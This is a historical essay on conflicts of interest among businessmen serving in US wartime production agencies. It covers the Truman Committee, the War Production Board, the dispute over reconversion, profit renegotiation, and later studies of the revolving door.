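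The need for unanimity may have made the committee more cautious. Critics complained that it avoided controversial subjects, including allegations from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People that military contractors discriminated in hiring. They also doubted its finding that a Democratic senator who had accepted a swimming pool from a war contractor had done nothing for him in return, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. Having to agree unanimously probably also made members easier on fellow senators than on steel companies.

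The most important difference between the Truman and Nye committees was that Truman's reported while officials could still change course. Often a telephone call or the threat of an investigation was enough to make them do so. After Pearl Harbor, critics in the White House and Congress wanted to shut the committee down for the duration of the war, but its members argued that the war made their work more necessary, and the committee survived.

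### The January 1942 report

By then the committee had found that, between 1 June 1940 and 30 April 1941, the army and navy gave contracts worth almost $3 billion to 66 firms whose officials had served the government for a dollar a year. Truman repeated the figure in his memoirs. It is weaker evidence of favoritism than it looks, because the government borrowed executives mainly from large manufacturers, which were the companies that could build ships and aircraft in quantity. They would have won much of this work even if none of their executives had joined the government.

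In its report of January 1942, the committee made a different argument, which did not depend on anybody having steered a contract to his own firm. The dollar-a-year and unpaid men had to approve all important procurement contracts, so these contracts had to fit the ideas about business they had formed while running large companies. According to the passages Glotzer quotes, such men naturally believed that only companies like their own could handle defence work, and that there was no time to consider smaller ones. They did not think a large company should have to subcontract work it could profitably do itself. Nor did they think producers of strategic materials should have to expand, even at public expense, if the extra capacity might hurt their profits after the war.

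The committee's passages describe very well how an industry's outlook can shape policy, but they have gaps as proof. Newspapers complained that the committee generalised and should have named names. The complaint was fair, because the passages don't show which official turned down which small company, or whether the company could have done the job. The official history acknowledges that large firms got most of the contracts, but finds it difficult to calculate whether this was more than their share of peacetime production. It blames the government for failing to plan for small factories. Roosevelt had set up a Contract Distribution Division in September 1941 to find these factories work, but it produced a lot of publicity and few contracts.

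The committee wanted these men to cut their ties with their companies and recommended that the government pay their salaries. Neither step would have changed their outlook. Another approach, suggested by the example of Henderson's agency, is to give people from outside the industry enough authority to overrule the executives. Roosevelt had partly done this with his August board.

Defenders of the system answered, as Nelson did, that government pay would not attract executives. Their best evidence was what the executives had already done. In 1940 many manufacturers did not want arms contracts because they remembered Congress investigating the munitions makers of the last war. Knudsen, Nelson and other businessmen persuaded and pressed them to sign. They also pushed the army and navy, which were used to buying small quantities slowly and carefully, to adopt faster methods. A civil servant without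 standing in industry would have struggled to do either.

But the argument applies to some jobs much better than others. The Bureau of Research and Statistics, under the economist Stacy May, did most of the work of estimating how much aluminium or copper the war would take, and this required statisticians rather than company presidents. Approving contracts is a harder case, because an official needs to know the industry to judge whether a factory can deliver, but a continuing company salary is also most troubling there. The defenders needed to show that the government could not fill those posts with people who had left their firms, not just that talent was scarce in general.

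In the same week as the report, Roosevelt put Nelson in charge of war production, and on 16 January 1942 he created the War Production Board, which took over the powers of the Office of Production Management and the August board. Time later said the Truman Committee had "bludgeoned the President" into it. The official history gives more weight to Pearl Harbor, which made a stronger agency politically possible. Both explanations could be true. Nelson still kept the dollar-a-year men, but under new rules.

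## The War Production Board, 1942 to 1945

Roosevelt gave the War Production Board all his powers over industry, raw materials, factories, priorities and rationing, but according to *Defensive War*, another part of the government's 1946 history, Nelson alone held those powers. The officials from the armed services, the price agency and other departments who met with him each week could only advise him.

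Nelson feared that a thorough reorganisation would slow the programme, so he kept most of the old staff. Most of the executives whom the Truman Committee had just criticised carried on much as before under the new agency. Knudsen left for the War Department as a lieutenant general. Hillman, who was ill, soon left too, and no other labour leader shared command as he had. The office that had been looking for arms work for small factories was absorbed into other divisions.

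### What the armed services kept

Nelson refused to take over the buying of weapons and supplies, although Roosevelt's order allowed the board to do so. Many people urged him to set up a purchasing organisation independent of the army and navy, but he told the Truman Committee that he hadn't considered it for even five minutes. He said the kind of men he wanted could not have come to Washington and held the contracting power "without having subjected themselves to great criticism". He also thought a change would slow war production, which had already reached $2.2 billion a month in January 1942.

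The army, the navy, the Maritime Commission and a few other departments continued to sign the contracts. This was probably the system's strongest protection against executives steering contracts to their own companies. A steel executive at the board could not award his company an order, so nobody had to rely on his honesty or check his shareholdings to prevent it. The arrangement protected the public from favoritism and Nelson's recruits from scandal, and he seems to have chosen it as much for the second reason as for the first.

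One drawback of this arrangement was that the armed services ordered the tanks while a separate organisation, the War Production Board, had to find the steel. The services also supervised the production of tanks, guns and ammunition. The board supervised more directly the goods that civilians also needed, such as trucks, rubber and textiles, according to *War Production in 1944* (Krug, 1945), the annual report by its last chairman. It did this through industry divisions, each covering one or more trades and often employing businessmen from those trades.

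The Truman Committee sometimes wanted more industry executives in government. In the spring of 1942 it recommended that the board put an executive "drafted from the industry" in charge of planning aircraft production, according to *Discussion of Truman Committee Report*, a reply to the committee's criticisms. The reply stated that the board's Aircraft Branch already did this kind of planning. The committee evidently objected more to the terms on which executives served than to their presence.

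### Dividing the metal

The economy used up its spare capacity during 1942, and by autumn war demands apparently exceeded what the country could produce, according to *Regulating the Flow of Materials*, from the same official history. Until then officials had relied heavily on priority ratings, which showed mills which orders to fill first. Ratings work badly when too many orders are urgent. If the army, the navy and the shipyards all hold top ratings and together want more steel than the mills can roll, the ratings can't determine who goes without.

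The board therefore had to limit the total. Its Requirements Committee added up what every claimant agency wanted for the next three months, had the claims cut to fit the supply, and divided each material among the agencies. From 1943 the board did this for steel, copper and aluminium under the Controlled Materials Plan. The army, for example, divided its quarterly share among its contractors, who passed portions to the firms that made their parts.

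All this depended on honest estimates, and manufacturers had good reasons to ask for too much. In *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1943), a confidential draft report, the Truman Committee explained that a company would be blamed if it ran out of metal and missed its schedule, but not if it ordered more than it could use. On 30 June 1943 companies reported holding 7.4 million tons of carbon steel, 2.3 million tons more than they needed for 60 days of production. About 31 per cent of their copper and 22 per cent of their aluminium was also surplus. The committee counted the armed services among the worst offenders.

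An official who had run a factory could recognise a padded claim. He could also approve one from his old company, or cut a rival's claim more than it deserved. Neither decision would have looked like a favour on paper, because the board was cutting nearly everyone's claims.

An official from industry might do more for his company by helping to write an order. The board's limitation orders often restricted a civilian product to a percentage of what each manufacturer had made before the war. Such a rule preserved prewar market shares, though it looked neutral. A company that had sold 30 per cent of the country's stoves would keep 30 per cent of a smaller market, and a newcomer with no prewar sales would get nothing. An official from the biggest stove maker could sincerely propose this rule as the fairest and simplest. Companies could also appeal for exemptions, which gave officials another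 chance to help a particular firm.

Several people besides the division chief looked at an order before the board issued it. The General Counsel's office helped to draft 2,682 orders, regulations and amendments in 1944, an average of more than seven a day. At that pace the lawyers could probably catch an order written to suit one company, but they were less likely to know whether stove makers needed 60 or 70 per cent of the steel they had used before.

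Nelson had also set up a Planning Committee under the economist Robert Nathan to study the whole programme and suggest policy. It ran no operations, and it gave Nelson advice from people who had no jobs in industry to return to. The committee's minutes, which the War Production Board (1946) published, end in April 1943, so it was gone before the argument about civilian production began later that year.

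### Nelson's defence and the board's rules

On 28 January 1942, twelve days after Roosevelt created the board, Nelson defended the dollar-a-year men before the Truman Committee. He said he had to have them because the work required their knowledge of business, according to a press caption kept by the Truman Library (1942). He also accused the committee of hampering him by frightening away businessmen the war effort badly needed. Time welcomed "a real fight, out in the open", after the muffled quarrels of the old defence agencies.

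The charge that criticism frightened executives away is hard to test, since nobody counted those who chose not to serve. But the criticism didn't stop recruitment. At the start of 1944, after two years of scrutiny by the committee, the board still had 796 executives on loan from their companies.

Truman and his colleagues still disliked the arrangement, but they let Nelson keep it because they reasoned that a man responsible for the results should be able to choose his staff. In return, Nelson offered rules under which the board would appoint a dollar-a-year man only when it needed his particular ability and could not hire someone equally good on a government salary. The board also had his background checked, and once in office he could not make decisions about his own company's affairs.

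Nelson's argument had treated a shortage of skill and a reluctance to take a pay cut as the same thing. The test for appointment addressed this weakness, at least by making officials look for a salaried candidate first. But the official who judged whether one existed usually wanted to fill the job quickly, and might know a suitable man from his own trade. A background check could turn up fraud or disloyalty, but it would turn up nothing against a respectable vice-president whose only drawback was that he worked for a copper company.

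The most useful of these rules was a recusal rule that barred executives from deciding their own companies' affairs. It would have kept an executive out of his company's appeal for more steel but, like the 1917 law, it let him help make rules for his whole industry. A stricter rule keeping executives out of their own industries altogether would have solved this, but Nelson had hired them for their knowledge of those industries.

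The board came to depend less on borrowed executives, whose number fell from 796 to 533 during 1944. Krug gives the drop as 36 per cent, but his own figures work out to 33. Both exceed the 28 per cent fall in the staff as a whole. The board was shrinking anyway and still needed to recruit some specialists from industry, but it filled more of its executive vacancies by promotion, and the proportion of salaried officials in those posts rose somewhat. Officials who had spent two years allocating steel had learned a good deal about it. The case for loans was therefore much stronger in early 1942 than in 1944, and a fixed term for each loan, with a salaried deputy learning the job, might have ended the practice sooner.

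### Committees that could only advise

The board also needed advice from companies that had not lent it anybody. During 1944 it had 1,009 industry advisory committees, which held 1,328 formal meetings. A division convened a committee when, for example, it wanted to change an order or an industry was missing its schedules. Krug reports that a government official chaired the meetings, that small and medium-sized companies had fair representation beside the large ones, and that the board circulated summaries of most meetings to tell the rest of the industry what had been discussed. The committees did not determine policy, and the division had to write its own order after hearing their advice.

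Under the War Production Board, companies in the same trade met with an official present, and competitors who had not been invited could find out afterwards what the companies had told the official. This was an improvement on September 1917, when the War Industries Board left the room so that the steelmakers could agree on their prices.

The formal separation between advice and decision meant very little if the division chief was himself on loan from the industry. He might agree with his old colleagues' advice because he had always thought the same, and issue it as the government's decision. Putting a union member or a customer on the same committee would have helped more than another rule about the chair. The board did have separate labour advisory committees, but by the end of 1944 it had set up only 26 and was forming about as many again, while 773 industry committees were active.

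Antitrust law explains much of the care about procedure. Competitors who meet to discuss output and prices risk prosecution for conspiracy. In 1941 many manufacturers who wanted to follow the Office of Production Management's lead were afraid of Thurman Arnold, the Justice Department's chief antitrust prosecutor. Time reported that Attorney General Jackson had removed this fear by announcing that he would not prosecute industry committees the office had approved. In exchange, the Antitrust Division helped police the defence programme. When Henderson's price agency suspected companies of illegal collusion on production, prices or patents, it could certify the case, and the division would investigate and prosecute at once.

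Congress strengthened antitrust clearance in June 1942. After consulting the attorney general, the board's chairman could certify in writing that a particular action was necessary to the war, and companies that took it at his written request were protected from antitrust suits. This was better than a general amnesty because the chairman had to name the action and sign for it, and a company that went further than the request lost its protection. The government was less exact about existing cases. It suspended a number of antitrust suits in late 1942 and did not resume them until December 1944, so some companies gained a two-year delay for reasons unrelated to whether they had broken the law.

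### Guthrie resigns

In March 1942, as Nelson was finishing his first 60 days, Robert Guthrie resigned as chief of the board's textile, clothing and equipage division, and a couple of his assistants resigned with him. Guthrie blamed dollar-a-year men for the way the board was running the conversion from civilian to war goods, and he protested that he could not get honest cooperation.

He complained more about industry favouritism and industry outlook than about anyone steering a contract. Philip Reed, the chairman of General Electric, oversaw the industry branches. His company made radios and refrigerators, and each month that the board let production of such goods continue, manufacturers could keep selling them to customers who had money and expected shortages. Reed therefore had a clear conflict of interest over conversion to war production. The ban on officials deciding their own companies'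 affairs did not resolve it, because the decision to stop making refrigerators applied to every manufacturer.

The board could point to its public statements. *Converting Industry* (War Production Board, 1942) contains the transcript of a meeting with trade paper editors on 13 February, a month before the resignation, at which Nelson explained why industry must convert and Reed described the procedure. The board could also argue that it did not control conversion alone. It could forbid a factory to make washing machines, but only the army or navy could give the factory a contract for something else. If the order had come months before the contract, the plant would have closed and its workers would have dispersed. This difficulty resulted from Nelson's decision about purchasing, and it meant that an honest official might have moved slowly for the same reasons a biased one would have given.

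Guthrie had good reason to want industry converted quickly. When the country entered the war, only about 15 per cent of its industrial production was for military use, and every refrigerator used steel and copper that the services would soon be short of. He also had reason to distrust manufacturers who said their plants could not change over. The Truman Committee later called the 1941 claim that car plants could not make war materials simply baseless. But Guthrie was not responsible for the car industry, and the committee's judgment of that claim doesn't prove that the industries he dealt with were stalling.

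Truman (1942), in *Investigation of national defense program*, reported to the Senate on Guthrie's charges and the conversion of consumer industries in particular. May (1942), in a report of the same title, covered the resignation and the accusations for the House. Roland (1942), in *Guthrie Resignation Shows Bosses Can't Plan Production*, an article in a Trotskyist weekly, predicted an investigation and "lots of talk", and said that Guthrie, a "former sewing machine monopolist", had no intention of exposing what was really going on.

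That sneer shows that the man who accused the businessmen was a businessman too. He had the background that was supposed to make officials go easy on manufacturers, and he lost patience with them anyway. People from the same industry tend to share an outlook, but they can also disagree strongly. It also took someone with Guthrie's experience, inside the board, to say that a factory could convert faster than its owner admitted. A foreman could write to the Truman Committee about faulty steel, but he could not have known that an office in Washington was slow to issue an order.

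### The fight over civilian production

By late 1943, materials were becoming plentiful and the services were starting to cancel contracts. The board now had to decide when to let factories make civilian goods again and which ones should go first.

On 30 November 1943 the board adopted a cautious policy of permitting more civilian production where an area had spare workers, plants and materials, as long as this did not interfere with more urgent work. Nelson then went further. In February 1944 he said that small business must have the first opportunity to reconvert, and in March the board announced that individual firms could resume civilian production even before their competitors. Established firms would get priority for materials, but the board would not shut out new ones.

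The case for an early start was partly humane and partly legal. In May 1944 the navy cut back its fighter plane contract with the Brewster company in Long Island City, which showed the harm to workers when a big order ended suddenly. Small firms were especially vulnerable because large contractors tended to take work back from their subcontractors when orders fell, and small companies had no reserves to last until peace. The board also believed that it had no right to keep its restrictions once the war no longer required them.

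The armed services answered that the war was not over. They argued that workers who heard that factories were making vacuum cleaners might conclude it nearly was, and leave their war jobs to get peacetime work before the soldiers came home. This was hard to call unreasonable while troops were fighting in Normandy. The services also wanted to stop the expansion of nonessential production altogether, because they thought the public needed a sense of urgency.

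The Truman Committee did not think the services should decide the question. In its 1943 draft, it pointed out that the services' prewar plans for industry had borne little resemblance to what industry actually did. It also objected to public speeches in which army officers suggested continuing war contracts until industry was ready for peace. The committee said that Congress had not voted money for that purpose and that the terms of peacetime business were "not a military function". It wanted companies whose war contracts had ended to take up other war work if there was a real need for it, and otherwise to be free to make civilian goods. It also wanted no favouritism in choosing whose contracts to cut.

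A commercial quarrel lay behind all this. A large appliance maker busy with war orders could do nothing while a small competitor whose contract had ended went back to making stoves, signed up dealers and got its name known. The large company had a fair grievance, since it would be losing ground because it was still serving the war. But making every firm wait until all could start together would have favored the large company, which could survive the delay, while the small one might go bankrupt before the starting date. Any rule about timing would help some firms over others, so officials had no impartial option.

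The business backgrounds of the two men at the top of the board are weak evidence of their motives. Charles E. Wilson, Nelson's executive vice-chairman, had been president of General Electric, which stood to lose if others got back into the appliance market first. People accused him of opposing reconversion. Nelson came from Sears, Roebuck, a retailer that had been short of appliances for two years and would have welcomed them from any manufacturer. Their companies' interests closely match the positions people ascribed to them, but so do their jobs on the board. Wilson chaired the committee that scheduled war production and would have had to explain any shortage of shells, while Nelson was responsible for the whole economy, including the towns where war plants were closing.

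Nelson announced on 18 June 1944 that he would issue four orders to begin reconversion. James Byrnes, whose Office of War Mobilization had ranked above the board since May 1943, asked the board and the services to agree, and on 11 July Wilson set staggered dates for the orders. This suggests that Wilson was not determined to block reconversion, although the staggering delayed the most important order until August. The first order relaxed the controls on aluminium. The second let companies build experimental models of postwar products but not exhibit them to the trade or the public, which limited the head start any company could gain. An order on machine tools followed.

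The last, on 15 August, created "spot" authorisation. A manufacturer could apply to make a restricted civilian product if he had workers and machines not needed for more urgent work. A local committee of officials from several agencies had to approve the application, and the War Manpower Commission had to certify that the labour was available. This moved the decision from the industry divisions, where executives on loan were concentrated, to people who knew the local labour market. It was a good design for a dispute in which every large company had a stake, because approval depended on idle workers rather than on who deserved the market.

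Within nine days, Nelson had left on a mission to China for the president and Wilson had resigned. According to *U.S. War Production*, an August 1944 wire report published in New Zealand, Wilson complained of unfair attacks and of stories that he opposed partial reconversion. The report added that he had tried to leave before and that Roosevelt had asked him to stay until Germany surrendered. Wilson went back to run General Electric. Nelson resigned on 30 September, and Julius Krug, an engineer who had come from the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority, took over the board.

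Small companies got modest benefits from it. By 2 February 1945 the board had dealt with 6,593 applications and approved 4,989 of them, for goods worth almost $710 million. Establishments with fewer than 50 workers submitted 72 per cent of the applications and had the highest approval rate. Many wanted to make simple goods such as bed springs, kitchen utensils and lamps. But approvals for the last quarter of 1944 came to only $121 million, while the country was making more than $5 billion worth of munitions a month. Actual production was only a fraction of the amount approved, because new war orders were filling the idle plants.

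The board then tightened the rules. On 1 December it agreed with the army, the navy and the manpower commission to grant almost no spot authorisations for 90 days in areas short of labour, and it refused to exempt small plants as a class. The share of applications it rejected rose from about 16 to 38 per cent. The rejection rate rose from 25 to 58 per cent in the areas with the tightest labour supply, but only from 7 to 11 per cent in those with the most spare workers. These figures suggest that officials did base their decisions on labour supply.

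Krug concluded that fears of a drain on war work had been unfounded, since the labour came mainly from part-time workers, idle time in war plants, workers already making civilian goods and newly hired women without industrial skills. But he was judging his own agency, and the programme was too small to have taken much labour from war work. Its results don't show what would have happened if Nelson had allowed more civilian production in the spring. The services were right to warn of a long war, because the Germans held out through the winter and demand for munitions rose again. Still, their remedy would have kept some small factories shut in places where the workers weren't needed for war production.

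### Taking back the profits

Rules about officials could not deal with every excessive profit, because many had nothing to do with an official's favour. The armed services were buying goods that nobody had made in such quantities before, and neither they nor the manufacturers knew what the goods would cost. A manufacturer who overestimated the cost and then learned to build the product cheaply could make a very large profit without intending to.

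From April 1942, the law let the government renegotiate war contracts. The buying departments looked at what a company had earned on its war work and made it return whatever they judged excessive. Suppose a company charged $10 million for shells that cost it $7 million to make. If the department thought a profit of $1 million was enough, it could recover the other $2 million. The department did not need to show that anyone had lied, or that an executive in Washington had helped the company. In February 1944, Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto of a revenue bill that revised and continued the system and created a War Contracts Price Adjustment Board.

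The excess profits tax applied to profits from both civilian and military sales. A company chose whether to calculate its normal profit from its earnings in the late 1930s or from its invested capital, and paid a special rate on profits above that amount. From 1942 the rate was 90 per cent, with a tenth of the tax to be repaid to the company after the war. In the First World War, high taxes had failed to recover the steel companies' gains, partly because tax collectors could not understand the accounts. Renegotiation gave officials another chance to examine the books, this time contract by contract.

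The two measures overlapped. A company already paying the 90 per cent rate would have kept $200,000 of the extra $2 million in the example at once and another $180,000 after the war, so renegotiation cost it $380,000 rather than the full $2 million. Together the measures greatly reduced what an official could earn for his employer by steering work to it. They did this regardless of his motives, which is a large advantage over any rule that depends on catching him favoring his employer.

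The excess profits tax and renegotiation also weakened companies' incentive to save money. A company that paid the 90 per cent rate and wasted $100,000 lost only $19,000, $10,000 at once and $9,000 through a smaller postwar tax refund. The Truman Committee complained that many fixed-price contracts had been so loosely priced that renegotiation turned them into contracts for cost plus whatever profit the government would allow. A fixed price is supposed to reward a manufacturer for saving money, but that reward became uncertain if officials might later take the savings away. Neither measure affected advantages that did not appear in wartime accounts, such as knowledge of a rival's stocks or an early return to the stove market.

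Vannevar Bush faced a more serious conflict of interest at the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised wartime research on radar, explosives and medicine. His scientists helped to decide who received contracts, a role Nelson had denied his executives. Bush was president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, and his closest colleagues included Karl Compton, the president of MIT, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. All three institutions received contracts from the office their presidents helped to lead, and MIT received more than any other contractor.

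Bush's main protection against conflicts of interest was the contract, which paid a university's costs, including a share of its overheads, but no profit. MIT had no shareholders, so Compton could not make money for them by sending it work. He could still bring it equipment, staff and prestige, and scientists at less favoured universities had some reason to resent that. But the country's radar specialists were few and hard to replace, and Bush wanted them working together. Barring the leaders' own institutions from contracts would have meant building MIT's radar laboratory somewhere else, probably with many of the same people.

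## Did the executives' companies gain?

Most large manufacturers did well out of the war. Showing that a company did well because it had lent the government an executive would require comparing it with companies that had not lent one. A fair comparison is hard because the companies that lent executives were mostly the ones best able to make arms.

An invented example shows how badly that overlap can mislead. Suppose a country has 10 large manufacturers and 90 small ones. Honest officials award contracts purely on capacity, so each large company gets $100 million and each small one gets $1 million. Eight of the large companies and two of the small ones have an executive in government.

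| | With an executive in government | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 8, at $100 million each | 2, at $100 million each |
| Small companies | 2, at $1 million each | 88, at $1 million each |
| Average contract value | $80.2 million | $3.2 million |

Companies with an executive in government received 25 times as much on average as the others, even though none was favoured. The difference disappears when the researcher compares companies of the same size. If the eight large companies with an executive in government had received $110 million each, and the other two large companies still $100 million each, the same comparison would suggest favouritism.

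The researcher would need to match companies by industry as well as size, since a large aircraft company will win a bomber contract over a large typewriter company. The researcher would also want to know whether a company's share of orders was already rising before its executive took office. The value of a company's contracts also doesn't show how much it gained, because profit rates varied widely. Glotzer reports that a House committee on naval contracts found profits as high as 247 per cent on one small contract and 24.5 per cent on many large ones.

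Even a careful comparison would miss the bias that the Truman Committee complained about most. Suppose an official who trusts only big companies takes $500,000 of work from each of the 90 small ones and divides the $45 million equally among the 10 large ones. Each large company then has $104.5 million of work, whether or not it lent anybody to the government, so comparing large companies with each other would not show the bias.

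### What the historians disagree about

Historians have mostly argued about broader claims. Bruce Catton, a former information officer at the War Production Board, argued in *The War Lords of Washington* (1948) that big business and the armed services had run the war economy together and shut out labour and small companies. Paul Koistinen's later histories describe a similar alliance between industry and the military. Brian Waddell's *The War against the New Deal* (2001) argues that this alliance also weakened the reforming civilian agencies of the 1930s and left behind a state built around the military.

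Arthur Herman tells almost the opposite story in *Freedom's Forge* (2012). He credits the wartime output to the skill of businessmen such as Knudsen and Kaiser, and to a government that mostly did not interfere. Mark Wilson objects in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that this kind of account leaves out the government's part. Public money paid for many of the factories, and military and civilian officials supervised the work. Wilson also argues that business leaders campaigned to persuade the public that private enterprise deserved the credit.

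Wilson's point about public money is the easiest to check. *The arsenal of democracy* (Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf, 2018) puts federal spending between June 1940 and June 1945 at $31 billion on new facilities and $196 billion on supply contracts. The $31 billion seems to include some military bases as well as factories, but it is far too large to ignore.

Herman's claim is harder to test because nobody can know how production would have gone with a career official in Knudsen's place. American gross national product grew by 52 per cent between 1939 and 1944, but that growth doesn't settle the question. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the war economy, denies that production was a "miracle". The country had plenty of raw materials, good transport, a large skilled workforce and two oceans between its factories and the enemy, and it might have produced a great deal under several kinds of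 management. Comparing the cost of similar ships from private yards and the navy's own yards would better test what business managers added, though it would measure their work as managers and not as officials.

Catton, Koistinen and Waddell can use minutes and memos to show who held the important posts and who won particular disputes, such as the one over reconversion. It is much harder to show that different officials would have decided differently, because the armed services, for their own reasons, often wanted what large companies wanted.

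### Favouring one company

No published study appears to have matched individual dollar-a-year men to their companies' contracts. Roosevelt was uneasy about people at the defence commission who might profit from their business interests. In February 1941 he asked his budget director, Harold Smith, to look into them, according to Heath (1972) in *American War Mobilization and the Use of Small Manufacturers, 1939-1943*.

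The Truman Committee reported that 66 firms with dollar-a-year men in government had almost $3 billion in contracts. This is the nearest thing to a test of whether the companies gained, but the figure means little without a total to compare it with. Time reported that the Office of Production Management put all army and navy supply contracts for the year to 31 May 1941 at $9.8 billion. Six companies, led by Bethlehem Steel with $927 million, held 31 per cent of this total, and another 50 held 43 per cent.

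If the two counts are comparable, the 66 firms had about 30 per cent of the business. The 56 biggest contractors had $7.3 billion, more than twice the 66 firms' total. Even allowing for the extra month in the second count, about $4 billion must have gone to very large contractors that had not lent the government a dollar-a-year man. Some of these contractors may have lent men who served without compensation, and the committee's figure may leave those men out.

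A company evidently did not need an executive in government to get a big contract, but having one may still have helped. Whether it did depends on how much the 66 firms would have won anyway. Their 30 per cent share would look suspicious if they had owned 20 per cent of the suitable factories, but not if they had owned 40 per cent.

A researcher could compare the dates of the executives' appointments with lists of war contracts to see whether their companies gained. The Library of Congress (2013) describes a four-volume list, published by the Civilian Production Administration, of war contracts above $50,000 from June 1940 to September 1945. An earlier volume from the War Production Board gives each company's contracts in date order. These lists could show, for example, whether a truck maker's share of truck orders rose after its vice-president went to Washington. The most useful period would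 be 1940 and 1941, when dollar-a-year men still had to approve important contracts. The lists would not show other favours, such as extra steel or an exemption from an order.

The best evidence about individual companies comes from a much later period. In *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2012), Luechinger and Moser studied how share prices moved when presidents from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama filled Defense Department posts that required Senate confirmation. If investors expect a company to profit from having one of its people at the Pentagon, its shares should rise on the news.

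Shares also rise for other reasons, so the researchers first estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market. If a company's shares usually rise by 1.2 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent, they should rise by 0.6 per cent on a day when the market rises by 0.5 per cent. If they rise by 1.4 per cent instead, economists call the extra 0.8 percentage points an abnormal return.

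Luechinger and Moser left out cases where the company's shares hardly traded or where it announced other important news that day, such as its earnings or a merger. This left 85 cases, involving 72 companies and 58 appointees. The average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was 0.82 per cent, or $82 million for a company worth $10 billion. It was 1.2 per cent when the appointment came as more of a surprise. The gain was only slightly smaller after they allowed for movements in the company's industry, so investors were not just expecting good times for defence companies in general. When the researchers repeated the test with false announcement dates, between 30 and 150 trading days earlier, they found no gain.

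They find it hard to think of an explanation other than conflicts of interest, but one possibility is that a president who picks a shipbuilder to run the navy is planning to buy more ships. The shipbuilder's old company could then gain without anyone doing it a favour, and comparing the company with a broad industry index would not remove this effect.

Share prices also reflect only what investors expected. When nominees withdrew or died, their companies' shares fell by an average of 0.52 per cent, but with only 13 cases this could easily be chance. Earlier research was also mixed. According to Luechinger and Moser, shares in companies connected to Vice-President Dick Cheney did not react significantly to important news about him, while shares in companies that seemed close to Timothy Geithner rose strongly when he was chosen as Treasury secretary in 2008.

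Still, the result is a bad sign for the wartime system, because the modern appointees served under stricter rules. They were supposed to sell their shares in Pentagon contractors and stay out of decisions about their former employers, although some obtained waivers. If investors valued a connection under those rules, they would probably have valued it at least as much when the official was still on the company's payroll. But from 1942, the excess profits tax and contract renegotiation would have taken most of the extra profit.

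An executive can also be useful to a company after leaving government. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (2024) traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies. A company was more likely to win government contracts after it appointed a former regulator who had left the agency within the past two years. They think this is because such people know how the government works. Companies were also more likely to renegotiate the simpler contracts they signed after these appointments, at extra cost to the taxpayer.

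In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan studied an unexpected surge in defence spending, a situation closer to that of 1940. Companies that lobbied received about a third more in defence contracts than those that did not. Ağca and Igan found similar evidence for companies with politically connected board members, but they acknowledge that their data cannot show that the connections caused the difference. The companies that lobby may also be the ones best able to fill a sudden large order, which is the same problem as with the 66 firms.

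### Favouring large companies

Large companies got most of the work. The official history of the War Production Board, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020), reports that 20 firms received 60 per cent of the services' prime contracts in the last seven months of 1940. Kaen's *World War II prime defence contractors* (2011) reports that five companies received a fifth of the $175 billion total from 1940 to 1944.

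A wartime report on small business, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Is small business hurt by industrial mobilization* (2020), blamed the concentration of contracts on administrators "drawn almost exclusively from the ranks of big business". If they were the main cause, contracts should have become much less concentrated after they left government. The Department of Defense's *100 Companies* list for 1959 and its similar report for 1989 provide a way to test this.

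| Period | Share of the 100 largest contractors | Contracts counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to December 1940 | 86.4% | Army and navy prime contracts | Acquisition Talk |
| Second World War | 67.2% | $50,000 or more | Time |
| One year of the Korean War | 61.5% | More than $10,000 | Time |
| Fiscal year 1959 | 73.8% | $10,000 or more | Department of Defense |
| Fiscal year 1989 | 66.4% | More than $25,000 | Department of Defense |

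The thresholds differ, so small differences between the rows aren't meaningful. But the share in 1959 and 1989 was about as high as in the Second World War, and it was highest in 1940, well before the War Production Board took on hundreds of executives. Some Pentagon officials in the later years had also come from industry, but most of this concentration is probably due to the nature of the product, since, as Time put it in 1941, few companies knew how to make munitions.

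The officers who did the buying also had reasons to prefer big suppliers. According to the official history, they had been reminded through numerous investigations that they were individually responsible for seeing their contracts fulfilled, and they thought this would be harder if they spread the work among many small companies. So investigations meant to protect public money probably helped to direct it to the biggest firms. The army's own historians, whom Heath cites, admit that the army favoured big business at first but say that its attitude later changed.

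Rhode and colleagues give a better idea of how much existing factories mattered, although they tested for favouritism by politicians, not executives. They compared contract spending per head in the 48 states. Manufacturing employment in 1939 alone explained about 60 per cent of the variation. To measure each state's political value, they ran a million simulated presidential elections for each set of assumptions and counted how often a change in spending in that state would have changed the national winner. The states most likely to decide the 1944 election did not get noticeably more contracts than expected given their factories.

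That leaves much unexplained, and a comparison of states can't show whether someone favoured General Motors over another company in Michigan. In a footnote, Rhode and colleagues call it "unclear" whether the executives who headed the agencies created a self-dealing problem. They also could not explain where the government put its new facilities, since neither existing industry nor electoral value predicted it well. Officials may have had more freedom in those decisions than in ordinary contracts, which would make them a good place to look for an executive's influence. Rhode and colleagues also suggest that oversight by civilian advisers may have helped keep politics out of the contracts. If so, the executives may have prevented political favouritism even if they favoured their own companies.

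Heath thinks large companies got far more than their share of prewar production. He says that in 1939 the 176 manufacturers with more than 2,500 employees accounted for only about 11 per cent of manufacturing output, measured by value added. But these 176 were probably plants rather than companies. He describes them as 0.1 per cent of all manufacturers, which fits the small-business report's count of 184,230 manufacturing "establishments", and an establishment is normally a single plant. A company like General Motors owned many plants, so the largest companies probably produced much more than 11 per cent before the war. Prewar output is also an imperfect measure of capacity for war production, because much of the rest of manufacturing made things like food and clothing, in factories that could not have built bombers.

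Heath may still be right that the government neglected small companies that could have done more. He describes the Roosevelt administration's policy as ambivalent, since it made gestures to small business but gave big business most of the contracts and scarce materials. The Truman Committee's account of how executives thought about small firms fits this well. But the army's buyers, who had never worked for General Motors, had reached similar conclusions, so it is hard to say how much the executives contributed to the neglect.

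### Shaping the post-war economy

Just before the war, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney worried that concentrating contracts in a few companies would tie big business to big government, according to *World War II and the “Crisis” of Small Business* (2011). In 1942 Congress created the Smaller War Plants Corporation to lend money to small manufacturers and help them get war work. Its loan fund was small compared with what the government was spending on plants for large companies.

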